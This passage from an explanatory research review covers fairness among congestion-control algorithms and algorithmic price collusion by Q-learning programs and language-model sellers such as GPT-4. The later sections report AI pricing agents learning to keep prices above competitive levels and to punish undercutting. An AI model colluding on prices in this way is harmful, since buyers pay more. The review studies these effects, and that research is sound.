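Let B be the buffer size in BDPs and x the part of the buffer that BBR's packets occupy. If the buffer is nearly full on average, (B − 1)/2 of CUBIC's packets must remain in it after a loss. CUBIC's total data in flight must also fall to 0.7 times its previous level, which gives

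(B − 1)/2 + (B − 1)/(B − 1 + 2x) = 0.7(B − x)(1 + 1/B).

The first term on the left is CUBIC's data in the buffer after the loss, and the second is its data on the wire. The right side is 0.7 times the total just before the loss. BBR's share of the link is x/B. Solving the equation gives a share of 63% for a buffer of 2 BDP, 50% for 3, 34% for 10 and 30% for 30. The 40% in the example corresponds to a buffer of about 5 BDP.

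These figures assume that all CUBIC connections lose packets at the same moment. BBR's combined share then does not depend on how many connections use it, and at equilibrium the fraction of connections using BBR equals that share. With 50 connections and a buffer of 10 BDP, 17 would use BBR and 33 would use CUBIC. If CUBIC connections back off at different times, BBR gets more, so the model predicts a range instead of a single number. Larger buffers favor CUBIC because it keeps adding data until the buffer is full, while BBR stops at its limit.

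The researchers tested this with 50 connections on links of 50 and 100 Mb/s, with round trips of 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds and buffers from 0.5 to 50 BDP. For each setting they ran all 51 possible divisions between BBR and CUBIC ten times, for two minutes each, or 17 hours of traffic per setting. They then looked for equilibria, divisions where no connection would have gained by switching. These fell within the predicted range except in very deep buffers, where BBR often doesn't reach its limit. Repeated runs gave slightly different equilibria, because switching makes little difference near the crossing.

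The argument applies to any algorithm that does well when few connections use it. In smaller tests it also held for BBR's second version and for PCC Vivace, an algorithm that learns its sending rate by experiment. It did not hold for Copa, which is designed to keep delay low. Copa got less than its share at every level of adoption, so CUBIC users would have no reason to switch to it.

In a test with ten connections, delay hardly changed as more of them used BBR, until all ten did. BBR may therefore reduce delay as intended only if everyone switches to it, which would not happen in a mixed equilibrium. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, similarly found that BBR achieved low delay only when it did not share a buffer with algorithms that respond mainly to packet loss.

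Mishra and colleagues concluded that BBR was unlikely to replace CUBIC completely in the near future. Their prediction assumes long transfers, users who care only about throughput, and mostly equal round-trip times. In one test of 30 connections with round trips of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, they found equilibria at every buffer size, always with CUBIC on the shortest paths, but they had no proof for this case.

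### Short transfers and unsteady shares

Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers at Google, disputed the focus on long transfers in a mailing-list discussion that Taht (2022) started about the paper. Web pages and other short transfers constantly start and stop on real links, and the losses they cause can keep CUBIC below its fair share. In Cardwell's example of a broadband path with a 30-millisecond round trip and a fair share of 25 Mb/s, CUBIC can't use its full share if new connections cause losses more often than about every two seconds. On a 10 Gb/s path with a 100-millisecond round trip, a loss every 40 seconds has the same effect. He said that BBR is meant to cope with these losses, not to beat CUBIC when both carry steady traffic.

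This objection to the prediction is serious because, if CUBIC leaves capacity unused, a sender that switches to BBR can gain without taking anything from others. It may still gain when almost everyone else has switched, so the mixture would contain less CUBIC than predicted, or none. But Cardwell's figures are thresholds, and he did not measure how often new connections cause such losses.

Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, raised a different objection, that the two algorithms often fail to reach a steady division of the link. If CUBIC has many packets in the buffer when BBR pauses, BBR overestimates the round-trip time with an empty buffer (by about 34% in one experiment). BBR then raises its limit on data in flight, which causes losses and shrinks CUBIC's window. At the next pause, the buffer drains properly,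 BBR corrects its estimate and slows down, and CUBIC grows again. The shares swing back and forth even though neither program has changed.

They tested every mixture of ten connections on a 100 Mb/s link with a buffer of 1.5 BDP. BBR got more than its proportional share in all of them, and the swings were largest when one to five connections used it. BBR's average stays above the equal share until all ten connections use it, so by the earlier argument everyone would switch. This fits the finding that shallow buffers favor BBR, but it means the mixed equilibrium is not universal. *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*, by Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023), reached a similar conclusion from experiments.

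Researchers also disagree about which models to trust. Scherrer and colleagues found that steady-state models, including the one by Mishra and colleagues, predicted their results less well than a simulation of the changing rates. Sarpkaya and colleagues found the reverse when they compared an older steady-state model with an earlier version of that simulation. In tests of BBR against a single CUBIC or Reno connection, the steady-state model's typical error was 7% of the link's capacity, compared with 22% for the simulation. However, Sarpkaya and colleagues could simulate only nine seconds, which may be too short for deep buffers.

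### A rival that keeps changing

All these models describe equilibria between programs that don't change, but Google has released two new versions of BBR since 2016. The second version is much less aggressive than the first. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that it got less than its fair share against CUBIC in both shallow and deep buffers. The third falls between the other two. On paths with short round trips, it took close to its fair share in shallow buffers and less than its share against CUBIC in deep ones.

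Longer paths gave a different result. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, ran BBRv3 against one CUBIC connection with a 100-millisecond round trip. BBRv3 took almost the whole link when the buffer was 0.2 or 1 BDP, but at 4 BDP the two converged to a fair division. Sarpkaya and colleagues had suggested that such differences arise because CUBIC takes longer to recover from a loss on a longer path, and BBR can use the capacity in the meantime.

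Whether a website gains by switching to the current BBR therefore depends on how far away its visitors are and on the network buffers between them. Sarpkaya and colleagues cite the study by Srivastava and colleagues as evidence that minor adjustments within one version of BBR can significantly change its behavior. Even a small revision may make a calculated equilibrium outdated while websites are still moving toward it.

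### How much this matters on the Internet

BBR's current share of traffic is uncertain. A census in late 2019 found BBR on 18% of the 20,000 most popular websites and estimated its share of traffic at around 40%, according to slides by Mishra and colleagues, two of whom worked on the census. Sarpkaya and colleagues still used the 40% figure in 2025, citing the same census. There appears to be no newer published estimate, and the share may have risen or fallen a lot since 2019.

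Many operators may never make the choice that the equilibrium argument assumes, because they use their operating system's default. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) discusses what Linux developers should consider before changing that default. Such a change could move many servers to BBR at about the same time, including some that would do better with CUBIC.

*How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) questions whether competition between congestion control algorithms still matters much. Two connections compete only if they share a queue at a bottleneck. Internet providers often limit and separate their customers' traffic, most transfers are too short to compete, and video streams need only a limited rate. Brown and colleagues examined 9,894 speed tests from June 2023 and set aside 5,761 whose records were too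 short. Of the other 4,133, all but 35 were limited by the application or the receiver, or appeared to run over a cellular link.

Brown and colleagues describe this evidence as inconclusive, partly because a passive record can't show what would have happened if the sender had been more aggressive. If they are right, most websites have little to gain or lose from a rival's algorithm, and tests with a single connection are more realistic than they look. But they distinguish this competition from congestion in general. Too many short transfers or video streams can overload a link even when algorithms aren't competing, and a program that changes the total load then still affects everyone on the link.

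### A Netflix test that pointed the wrong way

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix limited the bitrate of its video to reduce the load on the Internet. Its traffic fell by 25% in many countries, and some networks became less congested. Spang and colleagues later ran an A/B test at Netflix to measure the effect more carefully. Sessions with the limit had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than sessions without it, as if the limit had made congestion slightly worse.

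They suspected that both groups were benefiting from the capacity that the limit freed. To check, they used two 100 Gb/s links that connected Netflix to the same Internet provider. Both links were congested every evening and carried similar traffic. In a week before the experiment, 50.8% of more than five million sessions went over one link and 49.2% over the other, and most measures of quality were similar.

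For five days, Netflix limited 95% of sessions on the first link and 5% on the second, so each link had its own A/B test. The researchers estimated the total effect by comparing the limited sessions on the first link with the unlimited ones on the second. They estimated the spillover by comparing the unlimited sessions on the two links.

| Measure | A/B test within each link | Estimated total effect | Spillover |
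|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 5% lower on both links | 12% higher | 16% higher |
| Minimum round-trip time | 5% and 12% higher | 24% lower | 27% lower |
| Time before video starts | No significant decrease | 10% shorter | 9% shorter |

The three throughput figures fit the formula for the total effect. At an adoption share of 0.95, the treated-minus-untreated difference of −5% and the spillover of 16% add up to 11%, close to the measured 12%. On the first link, congestion started later in the evening, ended earlier and was less severe. This benefited all sessions there, including the few without the limit, so comparing those few with the rest could not reveal the improvement.

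The A/B tests did give reasonable estimates of the 33% reduction in video bitrate, because the limit lowers the bitrate directly, whatever other sessions do. A test with a fixed background seems most trustworthy for effects that don't pass through a shared resource.

The experiment used about 14 million sessions of real traffic, which makes it stronger evidence than the laboratory tests, but it covers only one location and one Internet provider. Even before the experiment, playback paused to load in 20% more sessions on the first link than on the second. That would not explain the throughput result, since throughput had been similar on both. Few companies could repeat the method, because it needs two matching links, and only these two of Netflix's thousands were suitable. Designs that switch one link between versions over time don't need a matching pair.

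### Learned controllers among themselves and beside CUBIC

Some newer congestion-control programs use reinforcement learning, meaning they learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. Mazilu and colleagues tested three of them, Orca, Sage and Astraea, in 404 hours of experiments. Each controller shared a 100 Mb/s link with a copy of itself and, in separate runs, with CUBIC. The table shows typical results when both connections had the same round-trip time.

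| Controller | With a copy of itself | With CUBIC, buffer of 0.2 BDP | With CUBIC, buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astraea | Nearly equal within its training range | Fairly even | CUBIC takes almost everything on longer paths |
| Sage | Mostly even, but slow to settle | Varies widely between runs | CUBIC takes almost everything |
| Orca | Often uneven | Orca takes almost everything | CUBIC takes almost everything if it starts first |

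Astraea trained alongside several copies of itself, with a reward for equal shares, and it was the fairest of the three controllers when competing with its own copies. This training did not teach it to share fairly with other controllers. Its reward also penalized delay, so when CUBIC fills a large buffer, Astraea reduces its window, which gives CUBIC even more room. The result resembles that of the TCP-naive protocol from 2014.

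Sage's developers included CUBIC in training and rewarded Sage for dividing the link fairly. Their published test of fairness used a single network setting, and Mazilu and colleagues reproduced its result. In a wider range of settings, Sage got only a minority of the bandwidth. Adding an incumbent to the evaluator evidently isn't enough if the new system is tested against it in too narrow a range of conditions.

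Orca's results depended on which program started first. With a buffer of 1 BDP, an Orca connection that was already running took the whole link from CUBIC. If CUBIC started first, Orca never observed the empty link's bandwidth and round-trip time, and the two shared the link fairly. An evaluator that always starts the candidate first would record only one of these outcomes.

In these tests, each learned controller shared a link with either a copy of itself or CUBIC, but not with a different learned controller. The tests therefore can't show what would happen if several companies each trained their own controller and used them on the same links.

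### Language models as controllers

In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to control the window directly. After a set number of acknowledgments, a simulator gives the model recent figures for window size, round-trip time, throughput and retransmissions, and the model returns a new window size. With one sender on the link, their designs cut delay by up to 50% compared with traditional algorithms, with almost no loss of throughput.

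When three senders all used the language model, their shares of the bandwidth were uneven at first but became nearly equal over two minutes. When one of the three used BBR instead, it took the largest share on every network tested. An earlier design, which used the language model for only part of congestion control, also got a smaller share than NewReno.

A new competitor and a drop in the link's capacity look the same to the sender, because in both cases the round-trip time rises, throughput falls, and packets may get lost. A sender should slow down when capacity drops, but if it also slows down whenever a competitor arrives, it will keep losing its share of the link. GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards, but a stronger model would face the same problem if it received only these four figures.

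Qin and colleagues then told the model to increase its window sharply when other senders seemed to be crowding it out. On a network based on recordings from a train, BBR's share fell from 66.2% to 50.2%, and the shares of the two language-model senders rose from 21.5% and 11.2% to 26.9% and 21.9%. Average round-trip time rose by less than 1%, from 88.80 to 89.54 milliseconds.

The more aggressive prompt had only a small downside in this test, but the test included only two senders with that prompt, and BBR did not change in response. If every sender on a busy link used it, each might mistake the others' increases for crowding and respond by increasing too.

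## Simulated sellers that learn prices by trial and error

Pricing programs can also push each other toward an outcome that none of their owners tested. To study this, economists let two or more simulated sellers learn their prices at the same time. No seller is a fixed background for the others during training, so these experiments avoid the main weakness of the searches for system software. But a seller trained alongside one rival may do badly against another, which is a related weakness.

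### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. The seller keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every combination of a situation s and a price a. The situation is usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last period. The number estimates the total discounted profit from charging a now and choosing well from then on. After charging a, the seller observes its profit π and the new situation s′, and updates that one entry:

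Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)].

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all prices a′ the seller could charge next. Suppose the entry is 5.00, the seller earns 0.41, and the best entry in the new situation is 5.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the entry rises to 5.05.

In each period, the seller usually charges the price with the highest entry for the current situation. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, because it can learn about a price only by charging it.

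If the market follows fixed rules, a single Q-learner that explores enough will eventually find the best policy, which gives the best price for every situation. A rival that also learns changes those rules. Suppose the rival has since learned to answer the price in the example with a price war, and the best entry in the new situation has dropped to 4.60. The seller again earns 0.41 in the current period, but the update now lowers the entry from 5.00 to 4.97. What the seller learned earlier was correct for the rival's old behavior. No theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will settle, or that they will reach an equilibrium if they do.

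### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that they usually do settle, at high prices. In their main market, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If v(p) = e^(4(2 − p)), the first seller's share of customers is

v(p₁) / [v(p₁) + v(p₂) + 1],

where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. The formula gives these profits per period:

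| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

The last row shows the most profitable way to undercut a rival that charges the monopoly price. The undercutting seller earns a high profit for one period, and the rival earns less than the competitive profit.

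The programs chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each program's table had 3,375 entries, one for each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, after 100,000 periods a program still chose its price at random two thirds of the time, and after a million periods it did so 2% of the time. The researchers stopped a run once neither program had changed its preferred price for any pair of previous prices for 100,000 periods in a row.

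The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs of each. Nearly all runs converged, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods. The average collusion index was between 70% and 90% for every combination, and 85% for the one examined most closely. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Training in a real market would take too long. With settings in the middle of the tested range, convergence took an average of 850,000 periods, or about 24 years if prices change every 15 minutes. A firm would therefore have to train its program in a simulator first and guess what its competitors' programs do.

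### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show that the programs have learned a scheme of reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues tested for one by stopping the learning and forcing one seller to undercut its rival for a single period. Both programs then went back to their learned policies.

The rival cut its own price in the next period, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The first seller's cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered that seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average.

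Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting temporarily. They also trained programs for which punishment could not work. Programs without memory of past prices ended up close to the competitive level. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits, with an index of 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. The coarse price grid could account for up to 12 of those 16 points.

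### Rivals from another training run

In all these tests, each seller faced the rival it had trained with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested sellers against rivals they had not trained with. They trained many pairs in nearly the same market, with 20 prices instead of 15, then took one seller from each of two pairs and let them compete without further learning. The two training runs had differed only in their random numbers, so each seller's new rival was of the same type, with the same costs and customers.

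When the sellers were paired with new partners instead of the ones they had trained with, the collusion index fell from between 70% and 87% to about zero on average. Letting them play for longer made no difference.

Two other tests support this finding. Calvano and colleagues had rematched their own programs and let them continue learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026) trained 1,024 new pairs of programs in the original 15-price market and made 2,000 random matches between them with learning switched off.

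| Test | Learning after rematching | Index with training partner | Index with new rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On | 85% | About 20% at first |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | 70% to 87% | About 0% |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | 67% (from prices) | 13% (from prices) |

The last row looks lower because it measures how far prices, not profits, have moved from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A price index of 67% means a price of about 1.78, and if both sellers charge that price, their profit index is about 87%. The original result therefore replicates closely within pairs.

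Some rematched sellers earn even less than they would under competition. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found that two Q-learners trained separately can earn less than the competitive profit if neither keeps learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that 7.4% of their matches had average prices below the competitive level. If both sellers get stuck at the lowest price on the grid, 1.43, each earns 0.205 instead of the competitive profit of 0.223. A seller can also lose profit by keeping its price high while the new rival undercuts it.

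Eschenbaum and colleagues explain the collapse as overfitting to the rival. Two pairs could converge to the same high price but respond quite differently to a price cut, because each pair had learned its own way of returning to that price. When a seller from one pair met a seller from the other, their responses were incompatible and prices settled at a different level. As with KataGo, training against an adaptive rival can produce a misleading score if the rival is always the same.

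Collusion also weakened when sellers met rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners. The index fell by 72% on average, and most of what remained came from the lower-cost seller's high profit.

Further learning can restore high prices. In experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues, sellers that kept updating their tables after rematching eventually reached a fairly high index again, even without random exploration. Luo and colleagues put the time needed at roughly 40,000 periods, or 14 months if prices change every 15 minutes. That is much faster than learning from scratch, but a market in which someone installs new software every year might never return to high prices.

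Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained sellers that could see only their own last price, not their rival's. In some of their markets, mainly those with higher costs, these sellers learned high prices and kept them when rematched with new rivals. Such a seller can't punish undercutting because it can't detect it, so something other than the threat of punishment must explain its high prices. An entrant could also undercut it without any response until its owner retrained it.

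### Choosing a program for an unknown rival

A firm that knows its program will compete against unfamiliar programs might choose differently. Luo and colleagues modeled this choice as a game in which two sellers each choose a type of pretrained policy and a learning rate for adapting it before the market opens. The sellers then compete for 10,000 periods, or about three months if each period lasts 15 minutes, and their payoffs are the profits they earn during those periods.

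The researchers trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted them by their profit with their training partner and their profit against an opponent optimized to exploit them. "Colluding" policies did well with their partner but were easy to exploit. "Robust colluding" policies did well on both measures, and "less colluding" ones earned little extra even with their partner. Combining these three types with different learning rates, and adding a randomly initialized policy, gave ten strategies to choose from.

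When both sellers had a cost of 1, a colluding policy with a fast learning rate was the best response to itself, and the collusion index in this equilibrium was about 70%. In another equilibrium, sellers chose at random among colluding and robust policies, and the index was about 50%. These results exclude matches between a policy and its own training partner, for which the index could exceed 80%. So high prices can arise between programs that had not trained together, even when each owner chooses a program purely for its own profit.

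Less favorable conditions weakened collusion:

- With only 3,000 periods, or about a month, there was less time to adapt. Sellers shifted toward robust policies, and prices were less collusive.
- When sellers started with lower estimates of future profit, as if they expected an uncooperative rival, they also chose robust policies and colluded less.
- With costs of 1 and 0.8, collusion did not persist. The low-cost seller mostly chose a less colluding policy that hardly adapted, and the high-cost seller mostly chose a robust one to protect itself.

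Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 76% with a much larger cost difference, 1 versus 0.5. But their two programs had trained together with identical settings, and neither owner could switch to a better program. Luo and colleagues allowed such a switch, and the low-cost seller used it to compete.

The second learning method tested was UCB (upper confidence bound), which charges the price with the highest sum of average profit so far and a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. In equilibrium, sellers using UCB colluded more than Q-learners. Language models also had collusive equilibria, in a smaller test with four prices and 50 rounds. Each family of algorithms had at least one collusive equilibrium when costs were equal.

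These are equilibria only among the strategies on the list. When Luo and colleagues added one Q-learner with a random starting table to the UCB game, it became part of an equilibrium and was a best response to most of the UCB strategies. The same Q-learner had done badly against pretrained Q-learning policies. An owner who tested only within one family would have missed this result, and a real competitor can choose any program.

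### Punishment or a side effect of learning

Researchers disagree about why prices stay high between programs that trained together. One explanation is that a Q-learner updates only the entry for the price it charged, so it may keep charging a high price simply because it has seldom tested how well a lower one would do.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested this idea in 2022 with simulated sellers that maximize only immediate profit. The sellers used economic reasoning to work out what every other price would have earned, and updated those entries too. Prices fell to the competitive level, which agrees with the theoretical result for exponential weights, which also uses the profit that every price would have earned.

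Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference lies in how the programs explore. The programs that Asker and colleagues studied explored mechanically, whereas those in the earlier papers explored at random. Calvano and colleagues maintained that programs that update one entry at a time and explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

The 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is the most detailed test of the punishment explanation. When they repeated the forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then changed the test in several ways that should distinguish punishment from other explanations.

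When they forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival again responded with a sharp cut, in 960 pairs. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had found the same earlier. It isn't obvious why a rule that exists to stop undercutting would make a seller cut its price after its rival raises one, although this is consistent with game theory.

In 914 pairs, prices led back to the same point or cycle from all 225 situations in the pair's tables, so they would have recovered after any disturbance. Even untrained pairs, whose tables were random, returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, but they took almost three times as long.

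They also matched each seller with a rival that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. A seller that had learned that undercutting brings punishment should not have undercut this rival. Instead, 77% did so within four periods and never returned to high prices. The researchers wrote punishing strategies by hand that fit into the same tables, so the table format does not explain this result.

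Finally, they calculated the exact best response to each seller's frozen policy, accounting for how that policy would react. Switching to this best response would have raised the other seller's discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

This last result seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both sellers played best responses in about half of their runs and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Training may explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for a fixed two million periods, and when they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the possible gain fell to 10.4%. They think the rest of the gap comes from the calculation, and that the 0.2% measures the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned policy. Calvano and colleagues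 call their benchmark a best response but say they found it by solving linear equations. That fits Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's explanation, because finding a full best response requires taking a maximum in every situation, which is not a linear problem.

The two sides therefore agree that a brief price cut is unprofitable but disagree about whether that is enough. For owners with automated searches, the more ambitious deviation is surely the relevant one, because a search can find it. With 225 situations, finding it takes very little computation if the owner knows the rival's policy. These sellers are exploitable in the sense used in the Go experiments, and their high prices last only while neither owner runs a new search against the other's current program.

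Buyers whose sellers have trained together pay about 1.78 whether or not the mechanism counts as punishment. The explanation matters more for predicting what would disturb such prices. The audit suggests that replacing one of the programs would disturb them, at least until the sellers had adapted to each other again.

### Choosing the learning settings

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the settings of a Q-learner as its owner's strategy. Each of two owners chooses a learning rate, a discount factor and a constant exploration rate, with ten options for each, which gives 1,000 possible programs and a million pairs. The researchers ran each pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds in a simple market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The sellers learned from scratch, and their profits during learning counted.

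Only one combination of settings was a best response to itself. It had a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.278, so the program picked a random price more than a quarter of the time. Prices at this equilibrium were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs of sellers with the highest joint profits had unequal settings, and typically one seller explored a lot while the other exploited it.

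Carissimo and colleagues also conclude that gradually reducing exploration, as Calvano and colleagues did, is not a best response. They infer this because settings at the ends of the range were not best responses to each other. Their game included only constant exploration rates, so they did not test a gradual reduction directly. They argue that competing owners would not choose the settings that lead to stable high prices, and that such prices may therefore indicate that somebody coordinated the programs' design.

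This looks like the opposite of the 70% equilibrium that Luo and colleagues found, and the main reason is probably that the two games treat training costs differently. In one game, sellers learn in the market and lose money whenever they experiment, while in the other they start with policies trained in a free simulator. The second setup is more realistic in that real firms can simulate cheaply, but it also assumes that the simulator has the right demand and costs. The two experiments also used different markets, and nobody appears to have run both games in the same one.

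### Faster learning with neural networks

A modern learning method can greatly shorten training. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, which stores its estimates in neural networks instead of a table. The profit from one price therefore also changes its estimates for similar prices. The method can charge any price within a range, and it learns to explore more where its estimates are less certain.

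Frick ran 100 simulations of the standard two-seller market and stopped them after 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. The collusion index averaged about 30%, and individual runs ranged from 10% to 60%. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In most of the others, the gain was tiny, typically a few hundredths of a percent.

These numbers are weaker evidence of learned collusion than they may seem. Sellers who picked prices uniformly at random would have an index of about 40%, because most of the allowed prices are above the competitive level. The share of unprofitable price cuts was also higher, at 41%, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. The individual runs that passed the test are better evidence. In those runs, the rival cut its price after being undercut, and both sellers then gradually raised their prices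 again.

Even 50,000 periods would take almost six years at one price change per hour. Frick did not rematch the sellers but suggests doing so in future work. A method that learns 20 times faster might also recover faster from a change of rival, which would remove one of the main obstacles to collusion between sellers that have not trained together.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices

Some pricing software doesn't track competitors. It estimates demand from the seller's own prices and sales, as if the seller were a monopolist. Earlier research suggested that this could lead to high prices, and a short calculation shows how.

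Suppose a seller has no costs and sells 2.5 − p + 0.4r units when it charges p and its rival charges r. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, each increase of 1 in the seller's price lowers its sales by only 0.6 units, because the rival's equal increase adds back 0.4. A seller that ignores r would conclude that demand is 2.5 − 0.6p and charge 2.08, which is also the price that maximizes the two sellers' joint revenue. If the two prices move independently, the seller correctly estimates a loss of 1 unit, and two such sellers end up at the competitive price of 1.56.

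*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyzes this kind of market with random variation in demand. It calls sellers oblivious if they ignore rivals' prices and informed if they take them into account. When all sellers are oblivious and gradually stop experimenting, prices may settle near the competitive or collusive level, or in between, depending on chance. If they never reduce their experiments, prices converge to the competitive level, but the experiments keep costing them revenue.

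An informed rival can exploit the apparent collusion between oblivious sellers. If one seller stays at 2.08 in the example, an informed rival can charge 1.67 and earn 2.78, while the oblivious seller earns 2.26, less than the 2.44 each would earn under competition. Wu and Zeevi prove that informed sellers earn more than oblivious ones in a mixed market, and that every seller is informed in the only equilibrium. Prices then converge to the competitive level.

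Each seller benefits individually from modeling its rivals, but when all sellers do so, buyers get competitive prices. However, Wu and Zeevi's sellers choose the best price for the current period only, so they can't threaten or reward each other. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out collusion among informed sellers that plan ahead.

### Learning slowly on purpose

An owner can also choose how fast its program adapts. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two sellers that can each charge a high or a low price. Each seller earns more at the low price, whatever the other charges. Both programs gradually shift to the low price and eventually reach it at any learning speed, so the speeds affect only the profits earned along the way.

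The fastest program would always earn the most if its rival's prices followed a fixed path. It may not when the rival adapts, because one seller's price affects how much the other gains from cutting its own. In the earlier price game with only the prices 9 and 10, charging 9 instead of 10 earns an extra 4 against a rival at 10 and an extra 5 against a rival at 9. A seller that moves quickly to 9 therefore gives its rival a stronger reason to follow, and loses its advantage sooner.

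In markets of this type, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that under some conditions there is an equilibrium in which both owners choose a limited learning speed. In one of their examples, the best learning rate against a rival with a rate of 1 is 0.91. When undercutting is instead more rewarding against a high-priced rival, each owner always wants to be faster, and no equilibrium exists unless something limits the speed.

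Buyers may thus pay more than the competitive price for a long time, even though the programs are certain to reach it eventually. A regulator that checked only the final prices would miss this. The model has just two prices and no random demand, so it can't be used to estimate how long the delay would be in practice.

### What the simulated markets leave out

Calvano and colleagues included a limited form of entry. In one variation, a seller left the market and came back at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. This reduced collusion more than any other change they made to the market, with an index below 60% and best responses by both sellers in fewer than 10% of runs. But the returning seller had trained in the same market from the beginning, so the others had already competed with it many times. A real entrant would be new to the other sellers, and its owner may have optimized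 it against the programs already in use. The rematching tests cover sellers that are new to each other, and the best-response calculation in the audit covers optimization against existing programs. No experiment described here combines both with incumbents that then search for a response to the entrant.

Simulated demand also changes only in limited ways. When Calvano and colleagues made it jump at random around a constant average, the index fell to 80% with small jumps and 70% with larger ones. Real demand also has seasons and trends, and new products can change it permanently. If a program needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn a market, the market may change before the program finishes.

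The simulated sellers also have no managers. A manager might switch off a program that loses money for weeks, or notice that a competitor has installed new software and order a new search. This could break up collusion by changing which programs compete with each other. But managers could also support collusion if those at several firms chose similar programs with similar settings, as Eschenbaum and colleagues warn. Carissimo and colleagues say the greatest limitation of their work is that they don't know which pricing algorithms companies use.

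## Simulated markets run by language models

An owner who wants a pricing program that doesn't need years of training can use a general-purpose language model. In most experiments, a script prompts the model each period. The prompt contains an instruction to maximize profit, the product's cost, a table of recent prices and profits, and the model's notes from the previous period. The model replies with a price and new notes.

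The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, and it has no memory between calls, so a seller can adapt only because the table and the notes change. But the model has already learned a good deal of economics from its training text, whereas a Q-learner has to discover everything by trial and error. That took Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners hundreds of thousands of periods. Experiments with language models usually last 200 or 300 periods, which is two to three days if prices change every 15 minutes.

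### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 sellers into the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each seller saw the last 100 periods. The prompt did not include the demand formula or state that the rival was a program.

The experiment compared two prompts in 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit" prompt repeated this and warned against actions that undermine profitability. The "undercutting" prompt encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, sellers with the profit prompt also answered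 that lower prices increase sales, so the prompts differed in emphasis more than in information.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues replaced a seller's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war and reran the next period. This raised the seller's price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, but both changes are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.93.

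Fish and colleagues also describe the sellers' behavior as consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment they measured is mild. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, sellers given the profit prompt cut theirs by about 0.01 in the next period, and sellers given the undercutting prompt cut theirs by even less. The Q-learners had responded to undercutting with much larger cuts. The GPT-4 figure is an average over ordinary price movements, so a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

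The main result also held when the two sellers had different prompts or products of different quality. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, and prices again rose above the competitive level.

### Four models in eleven markets

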